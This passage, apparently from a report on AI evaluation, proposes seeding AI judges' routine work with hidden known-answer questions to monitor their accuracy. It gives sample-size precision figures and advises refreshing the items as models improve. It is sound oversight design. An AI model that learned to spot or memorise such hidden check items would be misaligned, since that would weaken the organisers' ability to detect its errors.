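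Between full trials, the organisers can mix questions with known answers into the judges' normal work. A hundred of these questions a month would measure accuracy only to within about 9 percentage points, and 400 to within about 4, so the checks will catch a sharp decline but not a slow one. The hidden questions should include many that the current model gets wrong, and the organisers will have to keep replacing them as models improve.
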